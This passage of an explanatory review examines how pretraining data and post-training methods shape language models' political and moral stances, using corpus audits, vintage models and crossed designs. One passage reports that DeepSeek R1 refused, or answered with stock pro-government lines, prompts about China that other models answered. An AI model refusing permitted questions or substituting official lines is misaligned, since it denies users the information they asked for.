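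To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had another model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. They made two versions of the dataset, one in which the supportive answer was always preferred and one in which it was always rejected. The table shows how much the share of the preferred stance on immigration changed in the smaller Llama model.

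| Method | After WildChat, support preferred | After WildChat, opposition preferred | After Alpaca, support preferred | After Alpaca, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| SimPO | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.02 |

DPO now had a large effect in both directions. Bhatia and colleagues say it amplifies a stance the model already has and moves the model only partway towards the opposite one. The immigration results fit this claim, but on abortion DPO raised the WildChat model's opposing share by 0.90, making opposition its dominant stance.

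They also conclude that PPO largely preserves the stances from SFT, which is true of the model trained on WildChat. After SFT on Alpaca, however, PPO had a larger effect than DPO when the preferred stance was opposition to immigration. The drift magnitudes published for the Alpaca-trained Qwen model match these in every digit, almost certainly because of a copying error, so the evidence for this exception comes from only one model, and it isn't certain which.

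The methods also differed in learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. It was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO and SimPO. The researchers followed earlier recommendations for each method and attribute the differences in results to the methods' formulas, but some of DPO's larger effect may come from its learning rate. In either case, a developer could change a model's stance by changing the training method or the learning rate, while keeping the same base model and preference data.

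### Training towards one side

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) deliberately trained models to favor one side of a conflict between two cultural values, such as individual choice and loyalty to a group. Their multiple-choice questions describe everyday decisions involving six such conflicts. For each side of each conflict, they used SFT to train separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama-3.1 model and a Gemma-4 model. They also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning from a reward model on Llama. GPT-4.1 mini was already an assistant, so its results show the effect of additional post-training rather than of all post-training.

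During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the models chose the side they were trained to favor on nearly all new questions after seeing a small fraction of the training data. They also favored that side on subjects absent from the data and when answering in their own words.

The training also made the models worse at taking the other side when prompted to, which they had done easily before. When they failed, they usually also couldn't identify which answer matched the requested view, so most failures were not refusals. A little training on identifying the matching answers raised the Llama model's success at taking either side from near zero to over 90 percent and mostly preserved its default preference.

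A model's default stance and the range of stances it can adopt can therefore change separately. GPT-4 plays political roles better than GPT-3.5 does. Size alone could explain this, but so could less one-sided post-training.

Dierking and colleagues also give a formula that explains how a small preference in the feedback can become a strong one in the model. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best possible result is

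new odds = old odds × e^(βΔ)

The odds are the probability of one stance divided by the probability of the other. Δ is the extra reward for every answer with the first stance, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose a model supports a policy in 40 percent of its answers, and supportive answers get 0.5 more reward. Training raises the share to 52 percent with β at 1, 89 percent with β at 5, and 99 percent with β at 10. Two releases with the same pretraining text and the same feedback could therefore differ this much because of β alone, which outsiders can't see.

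The researchers stress that their experiment doesn't describe deployed models, whose post-training combines many goals. Such experiments also need to compare fine-tuned models with each other, not only with the starting model. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trained one copy of a model to prefer coastal teams and another to prefer southern teams, then asked both nine political questions. The starting model nearly always gave the same rating when a question was repeated. Both copies' ratings varied more, and on some questions they centered several points away from the starting model's. But the two copies' ratings were similar, so the fine-tuning itself was probably responsible, rather than the choice of teams. A researcher with only the coastal copy might have concluded that liking coastal teams had changed the model's politics.

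### Base models compared with their assistants

Comparing a base model with the finished assistant shows the effect of a developer's real post-training. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) had each model vote 100 times between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The assistants built on Llama-3-70B, Mixtral-8×7B and Qwen1.5-72B chose Biden every time. The Qwen base model also chose him every time, but the Llama base model chose him 85 times and the Mixtral base model 47 times.

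Potter and colleagues also asked the models about the candidates' policies on 45 topics and scored how positive the wording of each answer was. On neutral questions, answers about Biden scored higher than answers about Trump, by 0.127 for the base models and 0.184 for the assistants. On questions about the policies' negative effects, the gap was 0.012 for the base models and 0.117 for the assistants. The researchers conclude that post-training amplified the models' leaning towards Biden.

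The votes are weaker evidence for this than they look. All 15 of the Llama base model's votes for Trump came when the prompt listed Trump first, and Mixtral's 47 to 53 split is consistent with random choice. The base models may have had the same leaning as the assistants but expressed it less consistently. The gap in positive wording is better evidence, although vague or rambling answers from a base model would also make that gap smaller.

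*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,222 questions. The average probability of "yes" was similar, at 55 percent for the base version and 50 percent for the post-trained version, but the standard deviation was 9 points for the base version and 41 for the post-trained one. The base version was close to undecided on most questions, while the post-trained version gave many firm answers, both yes and no.

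Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, collected 4,600 posts by about 200 politicians in 23 countries and asked models whether they supported or opposed the position in each. The models could also answer "neutral" or "not sure". In all three pairs of a base model and its assistant, the assistant answered "neutral" more often.

| Model | Neutral answers, base | Neutral answers, post-trained | Agreement across prompts, base | Agreement across prompts, post-trained |
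|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.1% | 22.1% | 60.8% | 49.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 11.4% | 56.9% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% | 16.2% | 56.5% | 54.2% |

The last two columns show how consistently the models answered five versions of the question. Gemma's agreement fell sharply after post-training when all answers were counted, but it stayed at about 68 percent when the researchers left out neutral and unsure answers. The post-trained model mostly switched between taking a side and staying neutral, rather than between support and opposition.

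Potter and colleagues found that post-training made models more partisan, while Osman and colleagues found that it made them more neutral. The results are compatible because Potter's study used a prompt designed to prevent refusals and Osman's offered a neutral option. Post-training can teach a model to take a side less often, and to pick the same side more consistently when it has to choose. A change in post-training could therefore make a new release look more moderate on one questionnaire and more partisan on another.

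### The difficulty of questioning base models

These comparisons are only reliable if the base models' answers are meaningful. In the study of 1,222 questions, the base version of OLMo, the Allen Institute's model, answered "no" to all of them, which gives no information about its politics. The assistant version answered "yes" to 66, but without a meaningful baseline, that increase can't show how post-training changed OLMo's political stances.

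Other base models answer almost at random. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that larger models without instruction tuning often gave each option about the same probability, regardless of the question or how Americans had answered it. The models also favored options in certain positions or with certain letters, such as "A". Evenly spread answers can earn a high alignment score, so a base model may appear to represent the public well until post-training makes it favor particular answers.

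The prompt's format matters too. Developers train assistants on conversations with a fixed template that marks who is speaking. According to *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), questioning an assistant without its template creates effects that a researcher would wrongly attribute to post-training. But using the template on the base model as well would put that model at a disadvantage, since it may never have learned the format.

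That study instead compares checkpoints from successive stages of post-training, all of which were trained on the template. It measures how far a model leans towards an option that violates a moral norm when the prompt has it act. Across 586 scenarios, this lean was 0.021 after SFT, 0.033 after DPO and 0.039 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The change is small, but the increase at the DPO stage is larger than chance would explain and remained after the researchers adjusted for the model's greater certainty. The comparison starts after SFT, so it misses the stage that had the largest effects in Bhatia and colleagues' experiment.

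Another remedy is to teach base models to answer questions without teaching them values. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) took 50,000 examples from a public SFT dataset, had a model discard those relevant to any of 66 values, and fine-tuned its base models on 19,748 of the remaining examples. This prepared the models for DPO, but the same method could get two base models with different training cutoffs to answer a questionnaire. Both would need identical fine-tuning, because even examples without political content can affect political answers, as the sports experiment showed.

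Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity while it processes a text, instead of asking it questions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for seven base models and the assistants trained from them. All seven base models already distinguished language about the five moral foundations. Post-training changed only some of these internal patterns, and its effects differed between model families. This suggests that pretraining teaches a model what loyalty or fairness is, but a model can recognize an appeal to loyalty without giving loyalty much weight in its moral judgments.

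### Releases that share a base model

Some developers have run part of this experiment by releasing several models trained from one base. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek built both its chat model V3 and its reasoning model R1 on DeepSeek-V3-Base, and R1's training reused some of V3's supervised fine-tuning data for non-reasoning tasks. If researchers run the weights themselves, without DeepSeek's serving layer, any difference in stance between V3 and R1 must come from the parts of post-training that the two models don't share.

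The clearest comparison concerns China. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 prompts that R1 refused or met with a stock answer praising China, but that three Western models did not object to. About 97 percent of R1's responses were stock answers, for example that Taiwan has always been part of China. A study that measured how often models answer would count these stock answers as positions, and they match the Chinese government's. V3 responded in the same ways but significantly less often.

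The prompt selection exaggerates this gap. If two identical models each gave stock answers to a random half of all prompts, and researchers kept only the prompts where the first model did so, the first would score 100 percent and the second about 50. A fair comparison would also collect prompts that draw stock answers from V3, or ask R1 every prompt again. Part of the gap may still be real, in which case the change in post-training altered how often the model repeats the official line, since the base model stayed the same.

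R1 gave its stock answers without the written reasoning it normally produces first. The answers may therefore come from SFT examples, perhaps including those inherited from V3, rather than from the reinforcement learning that taught R1 to reason.

There is less evidence on other subjects. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) gave R1 a bias score of 0.359 and "DeepSeek Chat", presumably V3, 0.262. Stock answers to prompts about China contributed to R1's score, so the gap doesn't show that the two models differ on taxes or abortion.

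Models with similar names don't always share pretraining. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) tested DeepSeek V3 and a model it calls DeepSeek R1 on 38 statements from the German Wahl-O-Mat. The second model was actually a Llama model, pretrained by Meta, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The prompts also differed. V3 stayed neutral until the researchers told it to assume the role of a voter, while the Llama model answered without that instruction. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of pretraining, post-training and the prompt.

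Fully open models are better suited to these experiments because some have checkpoints saved after individual post-training stages. *Represented but misread* lists checkpoints for OLMo 2 7B after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and for Apertus 1.5 8B after four stages. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) used such checkpoints from four open post-training recipes to measure how much a model's agreement rises when users state their own view. This increase grew during post-training in all four recipes, and in OLMo 3.1 32B it went from 19 to 42 points at the DPO stage alone. Preference training such as DPO can therefore change what a model tells liberal and conservative users even if it hardly changes the model's default stance. This supports the view that Grok's changed treatment of liberal users came from post-training, although xAI's recipe is unknown.

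### From what post-training can do to what it did

Open recipes leave out some of the training that companies do. The same study found that some recent frontier models resisted being led by a question that ends in "right?", while no checkpoint from the four open recipes did. The open models behaved like older commercial ones, which is consistent with the open recipes lacking a training step. Stance experiments that use these recipes could miss the effect of such a step.

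Bhatia and colleagues' models were also much smaller, with at most 8 billion weights, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes a last round of SFT for R1 with about 800,000 examples, three times as many as WildChat supplied, followed by reinforcement learning that included safety training. A larger and more varied dataset might dilute the influence of any one source. Bhatia and colleagues cite a later blog post about Google's Gemini as evidence that SFT also largely determines safety behavior. Their result may therefore extend to commercial models, although safety behavior is not the same as a view on immigration.

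*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models trained on different base models kept the value differences of their bases, even when the source and amount of preference data were controlled. This makes it harder to separate the effects of new data from those of post-training, because a developer that builds its reward model on a newer base may reward different answers even if the human feedback stays the same. The new pretraining text would then influence the language model's stances through post-training.

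Post-training can also weaken values that a model learned earlier. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) started with models that had learned compassion for animals in midtraining. Further training on helpfulness weakened that compassion, while training on coding preserved it. So the same new pretraining data could change one company's assistant but not another's, depending on what each company trains for afterwards.

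Because these experiments keep the base model fixed, they are convincing about post-training, but they can't show how much newer pretraining text would have changed the same stances. Bhatia and colleagues leave pretraining to future work. All four of their base models became more neutral after SFT on WildChat, which suggests that the choice of SFT data can matter more than differences between base models. But those models differ in developer and size rather than specifically in the age of their pretraining text. Pretraining and post-training data may also push stances in the same direction, as Ceron and colleagues found for the open datasets they examined.

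Suppose a new release gives neutral answers on immigration 20 percentage points more often than its predecessor. Bhatia and colleagues' results show that a different SFT dataset could easily cause this, but not that the developer changed its SFT dataset or that five more months of news coverage couldn't have had the same effect. Revised post-training would be a much more likely cause than newer text if newer text typically shifted the share of neutral answers by only one or two points. If newer text often shifted it by 20, the experiments would give little reason to prefer either explanation.

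## Corpus audits and models trained on text from different periods

The effect of newer training text on a model's stances depends on how much the writing has changed and how closely the model reflects it. Some researchers sample the training data and count the political positions in it. Others train models on different texts, sometimes from different centuries, and ask each model the same questions.

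### Counting political documents

Ceron and colleagues examined the training data of three open models, Olmo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B, chosen because their pretraining corpora don't overlap. They sampled 500,000 random documents from Olmo 3's main corpus and 200,000 from each of the other large datasets, and used all of the small preference dataset. They excluded the code and mathematics subsets and any non-English text. Two language models then labeled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. When one model labeled a document neutral and the other labeled it left- or right-leaning, the researchers used the left or right label.

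| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| SFT data | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

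Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, but the exact ratios are uncertain. At least 93 percent of each dataset is neutral, so even a low error rate on neutral text has a large effect. If the classifier wrongly labeled 2 percent of Dolma 3's neutral documents as slanted, those errors would make up nearly a third of all the documents it labeled slanted. When tested on news articles that people had labeled, it classified 14 percent of the neutral ones as slanted. The rate is presumably much lower for web pages, since most have nothing to do with politics. The classifier also missed 41 percent of the left-leaning articles and 25 percent of the right-leaning ones, which by itself would make the measured imbalance smaller than the true one.

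As a check, Ceron and colleagues looked up which news outlets the slanted pretraining documents came from. Between 80 and 86 percent of the documents they could match came from left-leaning outlets. However, 74 of the 94 outlets on their list lean left, so a corpus that drew equally on all of them would get about 79 percent of its documents from left-leaning outlets.

The post-training data is the most one-sided, which fits the strong effect of SFT on stances. Some of the imbalance may come from safety examples, since frequent topics in the SFT data include word clusters such as "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respect", which look like an assistant's replies to offensive requests. A classifier could easily label such a reply as left-leaning even if it was written with safety, not politics, in mind.

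### What a correlation over eight issues can show

Ceron and colleagues then compared the text with the models. Another language model judged whether each document supported or opposed eight broad policies, and they scored each dataset on each policy as

(S − O)/(S + O)

where S and O are the numbers of supporting and opposing documents. To score the models, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each, across many wordings. The scores of the models and their datasets had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly.

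Each correlation uses only eight points. The correlation is 0.88 for Falcon2 and its corpus, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. It is 0.66 for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, and the interval includes zero. The average covers seven pairs of a model and a dataset, but five are from the Olmo 3 family, so the seven results are not independent.

The coding of the issues is a bigger problem. Supporting the policy is the left-wing position on four issues and the right-wing position on the other four. The next table gives the counts for RefinedWeb and adds a hypothetical model that takes the left-wing side equally strongly on every issue.

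| Policy | Documents for | Documents against | RefinedWeb's score | Invented model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Liberal society | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Expanded welfare state | 658 | 310 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 | −0.50 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 | −0.50 |
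| Restrictive financial policy | 287 | 689 | −0.41 | −0.50 |
| Liberal economic policy | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 | −0.50 |

The invented model has learned nothing about which issues its training text is most consistent on, yet its correlation with RefinedWeb is 0.91, slightly higher than that of the real Falcon2. A correlation of this size therefore mostly shows that the models and the text both lean left. Testing whether models follow the text issue by issue would require coding every policy in the same political direction and using far more than eight policies.

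A model's match with its own corpus is also weak evidence of where its stances came from, because the corpora are so similar. Their scores correlate at between 0.93 and 0.997, so a model would match another developer's corpus almost as well as its own. The only clear mismatch in direction is on migration, which Pythia slightly favors restricting although the documents in the Pile lean slightly against restricting it. Ceron and colleagues call the link associative and say that it doesn't show how changing the data would affect a model.

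Pythia came out in 2023, Falcon2 in 2024 and Olmo 3 in 2025, but their pretraining corpora lean the same way on all eight policies. The strength of the leaning varies, with opposition to liberal economic policy about twice as strong in the Pile and RefinedWeb as in Dolma 3. Ceron and colleagues attribute this difference to how carefully each team filtered its data, but the age of the text could also have contributed.

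### Training an existing model on more text

Testing whether training text causes a model's stances requires changing the text. An early experiment of this kind is *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* by Feng, Park and colleagues (2023). They continued pretraining copies of RoBERTa and GPT-2, two models that were small even then, on news or social media posts from the left, the center or the right. On the Political Compass test, the copies generally moved towards the politics of the added text, though most of the shifts were small. Ceron and colleagues also say that this early line of research changed models' leanings slightly.

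Feng and colleagues also divided their text at January 2017, when Donald Trump first took office. Most of the models trained on the later text ended up further from the center than those trained on the earlier text. This is direct evidence that text written years apart can give models different political leanings. But they trained each model on only one side's writing. If both sides move away from the center, a model trained on a mixture of the two may not move at all.

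For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of books, laws, newspapers and other documents from 1221 to 2022, and continued pretraining separate copies of two Llama 3 models on each century's text. They then gave every copy the same fine-tuning on about 3,000 questions and answers, which GPT-4 had selected because they expressed no values and could have come from any period. Because the post-training is identical, any difference between two centuries' models must come from the historical text or from chance.

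The models answered 5,104 questions covering 19 dimensions, including dilemmas in which two moral rules conflict, the moral foundations, and four worldviews from traditional to "integrated". Qiu and colleagues compared the scores for each pair of centuries using cosine similarity, which measures how closely the proportions of two lists of scores match. On worldviews, the similarity mostly fell as the centuries got further apart. On moral foundations, it stayed high between all nine centuries. They published these results as color-coded grids, which show the pattern but not the exact size of the differences.

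The difference in worldview shows in sample answers about how God and the King are related. The 13th-century model replied that God is the ultimate ruler and that the King must answer to him, while the 21st-century model replied that it depends on the cultural and religious context.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that moral foundations look alike because some basic parts of morality have been fairly stable throughout history. The measure itself may be responsible, however. The scores are sums of probabilities, so none of them is negative, and lists of positive numbers tend to have a high cosine similarity. Suppose one model scores 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on the five foundations and another has the same scores in reverse order. Their similarity is

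(0.32 + 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.35 + 0.32)/1.90 = 0.89

even though the two models rank the foundations in opposite ways.

There may also have been too little historical text. Llama 3 had already been trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The 38 gigabytes of historical text come to roughly 10 billion, less than a thousandth of that, divided among nine centuries. Qiu and colleagues also used another modern model to clean up the documents and translate older English into modern English, which could have removed some period attitudes. They acknowledge that their models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values, and they later trained a second set in the hope of improving this.

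### Modern assumptions that survive fine-tuning

Experiments like ProgressGym will underestimate the effect of text if later training hides what a model learned earlier without removing it. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested how well a modern model can write like someone from 1905 to 1914. They compared giving GPT-4o examples of period prose in the prompt, fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on period passages, and pretraining a small model, GPT-1914, only on books published between 1880 and 1914.

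An automated judge estimated when each text had been written. Prompting GPT-4o failed, and most of its continuations looked like 21st-century prose. The fine-tuned model did as well as GPT-1914, and the judge's dates for both models' text closely matched its dates for real passages.

People were harder to fool. For this test, Underwood and colleagues selected 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, including descriptions of non-European places, which at the time often generalized about race. They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini again on these passages, always holding out the ones used to test it. Expert readers then saw four answers to the same question and had to pick the one from a period source.

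| Source of the answer | How often readers picked it |
|---|---|
| Real prose, 1905–1914 | 56% |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% |

The fine-tuned model was often convincing, but readers still chose the real passage almost twice as often as the model's. The difference between the two tests suggests that fine-tuning changed the writing's style more thoroughly than its assumptions. Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that simulating historical views reliably may require pretraining on period text. The reading test did not include GPT-1914, and that model's small size makes its prose less coherent, so they couldn't show that pretraining solves the problem.

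Their judges also had difficulty with attitudes. In a first version of the test, three experts judged whether individual answers were plausible for 1914. One question they struggled with was "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough". They agreed in 79 percent of cases, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

A developer can build a new release by training an existing base model further on recent text or by training a new model from scratch. In the first case, older text has already shaped the model, so a few extra months of text would probably change its stances less than the new cutoff suggests. Outsiders usually don't know which method a developer used.

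### Models that have never read modern text

Vintage models avoid this problem because they are trained from scratch on only old text. One of the largest is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*).

Even a cutoff date lets in some later text, because some documents carry the wrong date and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered the corpus for anachronisms, but talkie can still give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

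Post-training added more modern influence to talkie. Levine and colleagues first turned etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias from the period into questions and answers. They then applied DPO with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and finally fine-tuned talkie on its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They say that this inevitably makes its behavior anachronistic, and report that an earlier version wrote in bulleted lists after the process. The finished assistant's moral judgments therefore reflect both writing from before 1931 and the preferences of a model from 2026, in unknown proportions.

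Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on recent web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. This pair comes much closer to isolating the effect of the text than any two commercial releases do. They compared the two models on knowledge, language understanding, arithmetic and programming, but report no moral or political results. On the knowledge tests, leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap between the models.

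The twin models' training texts differ in more than date. Old documents exist only on paper, and scanning them introduces errors. In a controlled test, training a model on raw scans gave only 30 percent of the benefit of training on the same texts typed out by people, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. The web corpus also contains forum posts and product pages, whereas the old one contains patents and court cases. If the twin models gave different answers about divorce, part of the reason could be who wrote the texts and for what purpose.

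In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had talkie or GPT-5.5 judge morally contested situations as good, bad or neither, while 240 people tried to predict the verdicts. The study was mainly about the people, and those who predicted talkie's verdicts became less inclined to believe that morality has declined than those who predicted GPT-5.5's. Any differences between the two models' verdicts would be weak evidence of the effect of old text, because the models also differ in size and post-training. Yakura and colleagues point out that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff. They also warn that talking to a historical model doesn't establish what people of the period believed.

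In vintage models, the date of the pretraining text remains detectable after post-training. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures how well a model predicts a text in bits per byte, where a higher number means worse prediction. For talkie, the number was 41 percent higher on text from after the cutoff than on text from before it in the base model, and 42 percent higher in the assistant. For the study's own model, whose pretraining text ends in 1913, the difference was 30 percent before fine-tuning and 30 to 32 percent after it. Researchers could therefore estimate the age of an assistant's pretraining text even if the developer keeps the base model private, as long as they can read the assistant's token probabilities.

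### Why the effective cutoff is often earlier

A Chinese vintage model is a clear example of how a model's knowledge can thin out before its stated cutoff. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model on classical Chinese books written before 1840. The books carry no publication dates, so Liu initially sorted them by the first dynasty mentioned in their opening lines. This wrongly matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus contained 20th-century text but almost nothing else from after 1644.

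After redating the books, Liu tested the new model on year-by-year histories compiled after 1840, which were not in its training data. For each decade, he divided the model's prediction error by that of a modern model, to allow for some passages being harder to predict. The ratio was 38 percent higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. For four modern models tested in the same way, the ratio differed between the two periods by about 1 percent at most.

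The ratio rose gradually and began rising too early. It was 0.95 for the 1790s, 1.04 for the 1820s, 1.10 for the 1830s and 1.20 for the 1840s. Liu puts the real boundary nearer 1820, because the court chronicles that supply most of the late material stop in that year and officials didn't compile the next set until 1856. To check this, he trained two smaller models, one with the later court records in its corpus and one without. Their predictions diverged from the 1820s onwards, when the added records begin.

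The same thing happens to models trained on recent text, because people keep writing about a year long after it ends. A model whose pretraining data ends in June 2026 was trained on the first news reports about a law passed that May, but not on the court rulings, studies and retrospective articles that will eventually make up most of the writing about it.

A second reason has to do with how web crawls work. In *Dated Data*, Cheng and colleagues (2024) estimated models' effective cutoffs by giving them monthly versions of the same Wikipedia articles and finding which version each model predicted best. That version was often older than the stated cutoff implied. They traced the difference to two features of the training data. New crawls contain a lot of old text, because a crawler saves whatever is on a page that day and many pages haven't changed in years. The programs that remove duplicates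 also miss copies that differ slightly.

Suppose a 2026 crawl collects the current version of an article about immigration policy and eight copies of older versions on other websites. A program that deletes only exact duplicates will keep all nine if each differs by a sentence or two. The model is then trained on the older account eight times and the current one once, although the developer can truthfully state a 2026 cutoff.

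### What one to three more years could change

This suggests that newer text usually shifts the overall balance of a corpus rather slowly. In RefinedWeb, 79 percent of the documents that take a position on environmental protection support it. The next table estimates roughly how many percentage points that share would fall if a developer replaced some of these documents with newer ones. The shares of new text are hypothetical, since developers don't publish the real ones.

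| Support in the new documents | New documents are 5% | New documents are 15% | New documents are 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73%, six points lower | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 50%, evenly split | 1.5 | 4.4 | 14.7 |
| 0%, all opposed | 4.0 | 11.9 | 39.7 |

The General Social Survey recorded a fall of about six points in acceptance of same-sex relations between 2022 and 2024. If the views expressed in writing changed by the same amount, and new documents made up 15 percent of a corpus's text on the subject, the average view in that text would shift by less than one point. Few of the questionnaires used to compare successive model releases could detect a change that small in a model's answers.

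The last column describes a subject on which half of the text is new, such as a recent war or a technology that few people had written about before. A single new crawl could completely change the balance on such a subject. It would change very little on old subjects like the death penalty, unless people suddenly started writing about them very differently.

Issues on which the text is evenly balanced are another exception. In RefinedWeb, 46 percent of the documents that take a position on restricting migration are in favor. If new documents made up 15 percent of the text and three quarters of them were in favor, the corpus would be split about evenly. A model that always gives its most likely answer could therefore reverse that answer after a fairly small change in the data.

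The calculation assumes that a model weighs all documents equally, but developers repeat text they consider good and finish with a midtraining stage on selected material. If that material is mostly recent, it may influence the model more than its share of the documents would suggest. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that post-training amplifies a small difference between two base models.

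A developer's choice of sources can easily have a larger effect than the passage of time. The gap between RefinedWeb and Dolma 3 on liberal economic policy corresponds to roughly 26 percent support in one corpus and 38 percent in the other. In the table, new documents produce a gap that large only if they make up half of the text or are almost unanimous.

ProgressGym compares whole centuries, and talkie and its twin are about ninety years apart, so neither can measure the effect of one to three years of newer text. More suitable models exist in finance. According to Liu, researchers there have trained families of models with a new cutoff every year, to keep the models from using knowledge of later events when they make forecasts about the past. If these models were fine-tuned identically, a moral or political questionnaire would show how much their answers change from one year of text to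 the next.

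## Designs that separate the effect of data from the effect of post-training

In a crossed design, a researcher trains one base model on each set of text and then applies both post-training recipes to each base model. Outsiders who can't train models have to look for existing releases that approximate this design, and each of their methods depends on an assumption that may be wrong.

### The crossed design

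The next table gives invented results for a question about a carbon tax. The first two columns show the share of a model's answers that support the tax.

| | Old post-training | New post-training | Effect of the new post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old text | 0.62 | 0.50 | −0.12 |
| New text | 0.64 | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| Effect of the new text | +0.02 | +0.05 | |

The developer released only the model with the old text and old post-training and the one with the new text and new post-training. Between these two, support for the tax fell from 0.62 to 0.55. With the old post-training, the new text would have raised support slightly, but the new post-training more than cancelled this out. An outsider sees only the net fall and might conclude that not much has happened.

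The size of each effect depends on which change one makes first. If the text changes first, it adds 0.02 and the post-training then takes away 0.09. If the post-training changes first, it takes away 0.12 and the text then adds 0.05. Both orders add up to −0.07, and neither is more correct, because the developer changed both things at once. A reasonable solution is to average over the two orders:

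text: (0.02 + 0.05)/2 = +0.035

post-training: (−0.12 − 0.09)/2 = −0.105

The orders disagree because the effects don't simply add up. The *interaction* measures by how much:

0.55 − 0.64 − 0.50 + 0.62 = +0.03

The new text raises support by 3 percentage points more under the new post-training than under the old. This could happen if the new post-training rewards answers that cite recent evidence and only the new base model has learned any. Without this interaction between text and post-training, the new release would support the tax in 52 percent of its answers instead of 55.

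An interaction can also appear because support is measured as a share rather than as odds. Post-training that doubles the odds of support raises the share from 0.50 to 0.67 in one model, but only from 0.90 to 0.95 in another that was already close to the maximum. The choice of scale doesn't explain the interaction here, since multiplying the odds instead of adding the shares also predicts 0.52.

Interactions are harder to detect than the averaged effects. If each of the four shares has an independent standard error of 0.01, the standard error is also 0.01 for the averaged effects but 0.02 for the interaction. The effect of the text is then 3.5 standard errors from zero, and the interaction is only 1.5. These standard errors have to include chance differences between training runs, which a researcher can't measure by asking the same model again. The researcher has to train each of the four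 models several times with different random seeds, ideally starting from separate pretraining runs.

### What counts as the same text and the same recipe

Applying the old post-training recipe to a new base model can be ambiguous, because preference data often consists of answers that an earlier model wrote, and in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own answers. A researcher can reuse the old examples, or repeat the old procedure and let the new base model produce new ones. If the new model produces them, the new pretraining data can influence the post-training examples, and in a crossed design, that influence would be part of the measured effect of the pretraining data. A reward model raises the same problem, because it can inherit values from the base model it was built on. Either choice is defensible, but the results may differ, so the researcher should choose before seeing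 them.

The new text may also contain traces of the old post-training. According to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), the developers of Qwen2.5 used assistants from the previous generation, Qwen2, to filter and balance its pretraining data and to write some of it. If a crossed design compared the pretraining data of these two generations, the measured effect of the text would include the effect of the older assistants' judgments about which documents to keep. Researchers could separate the assistants' influence from the age of the text with a third corpus, made of new documents selected with the old filters and no synthetic ones, but this would require another pretraining run.

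### Cross-tuning and cognitive biases

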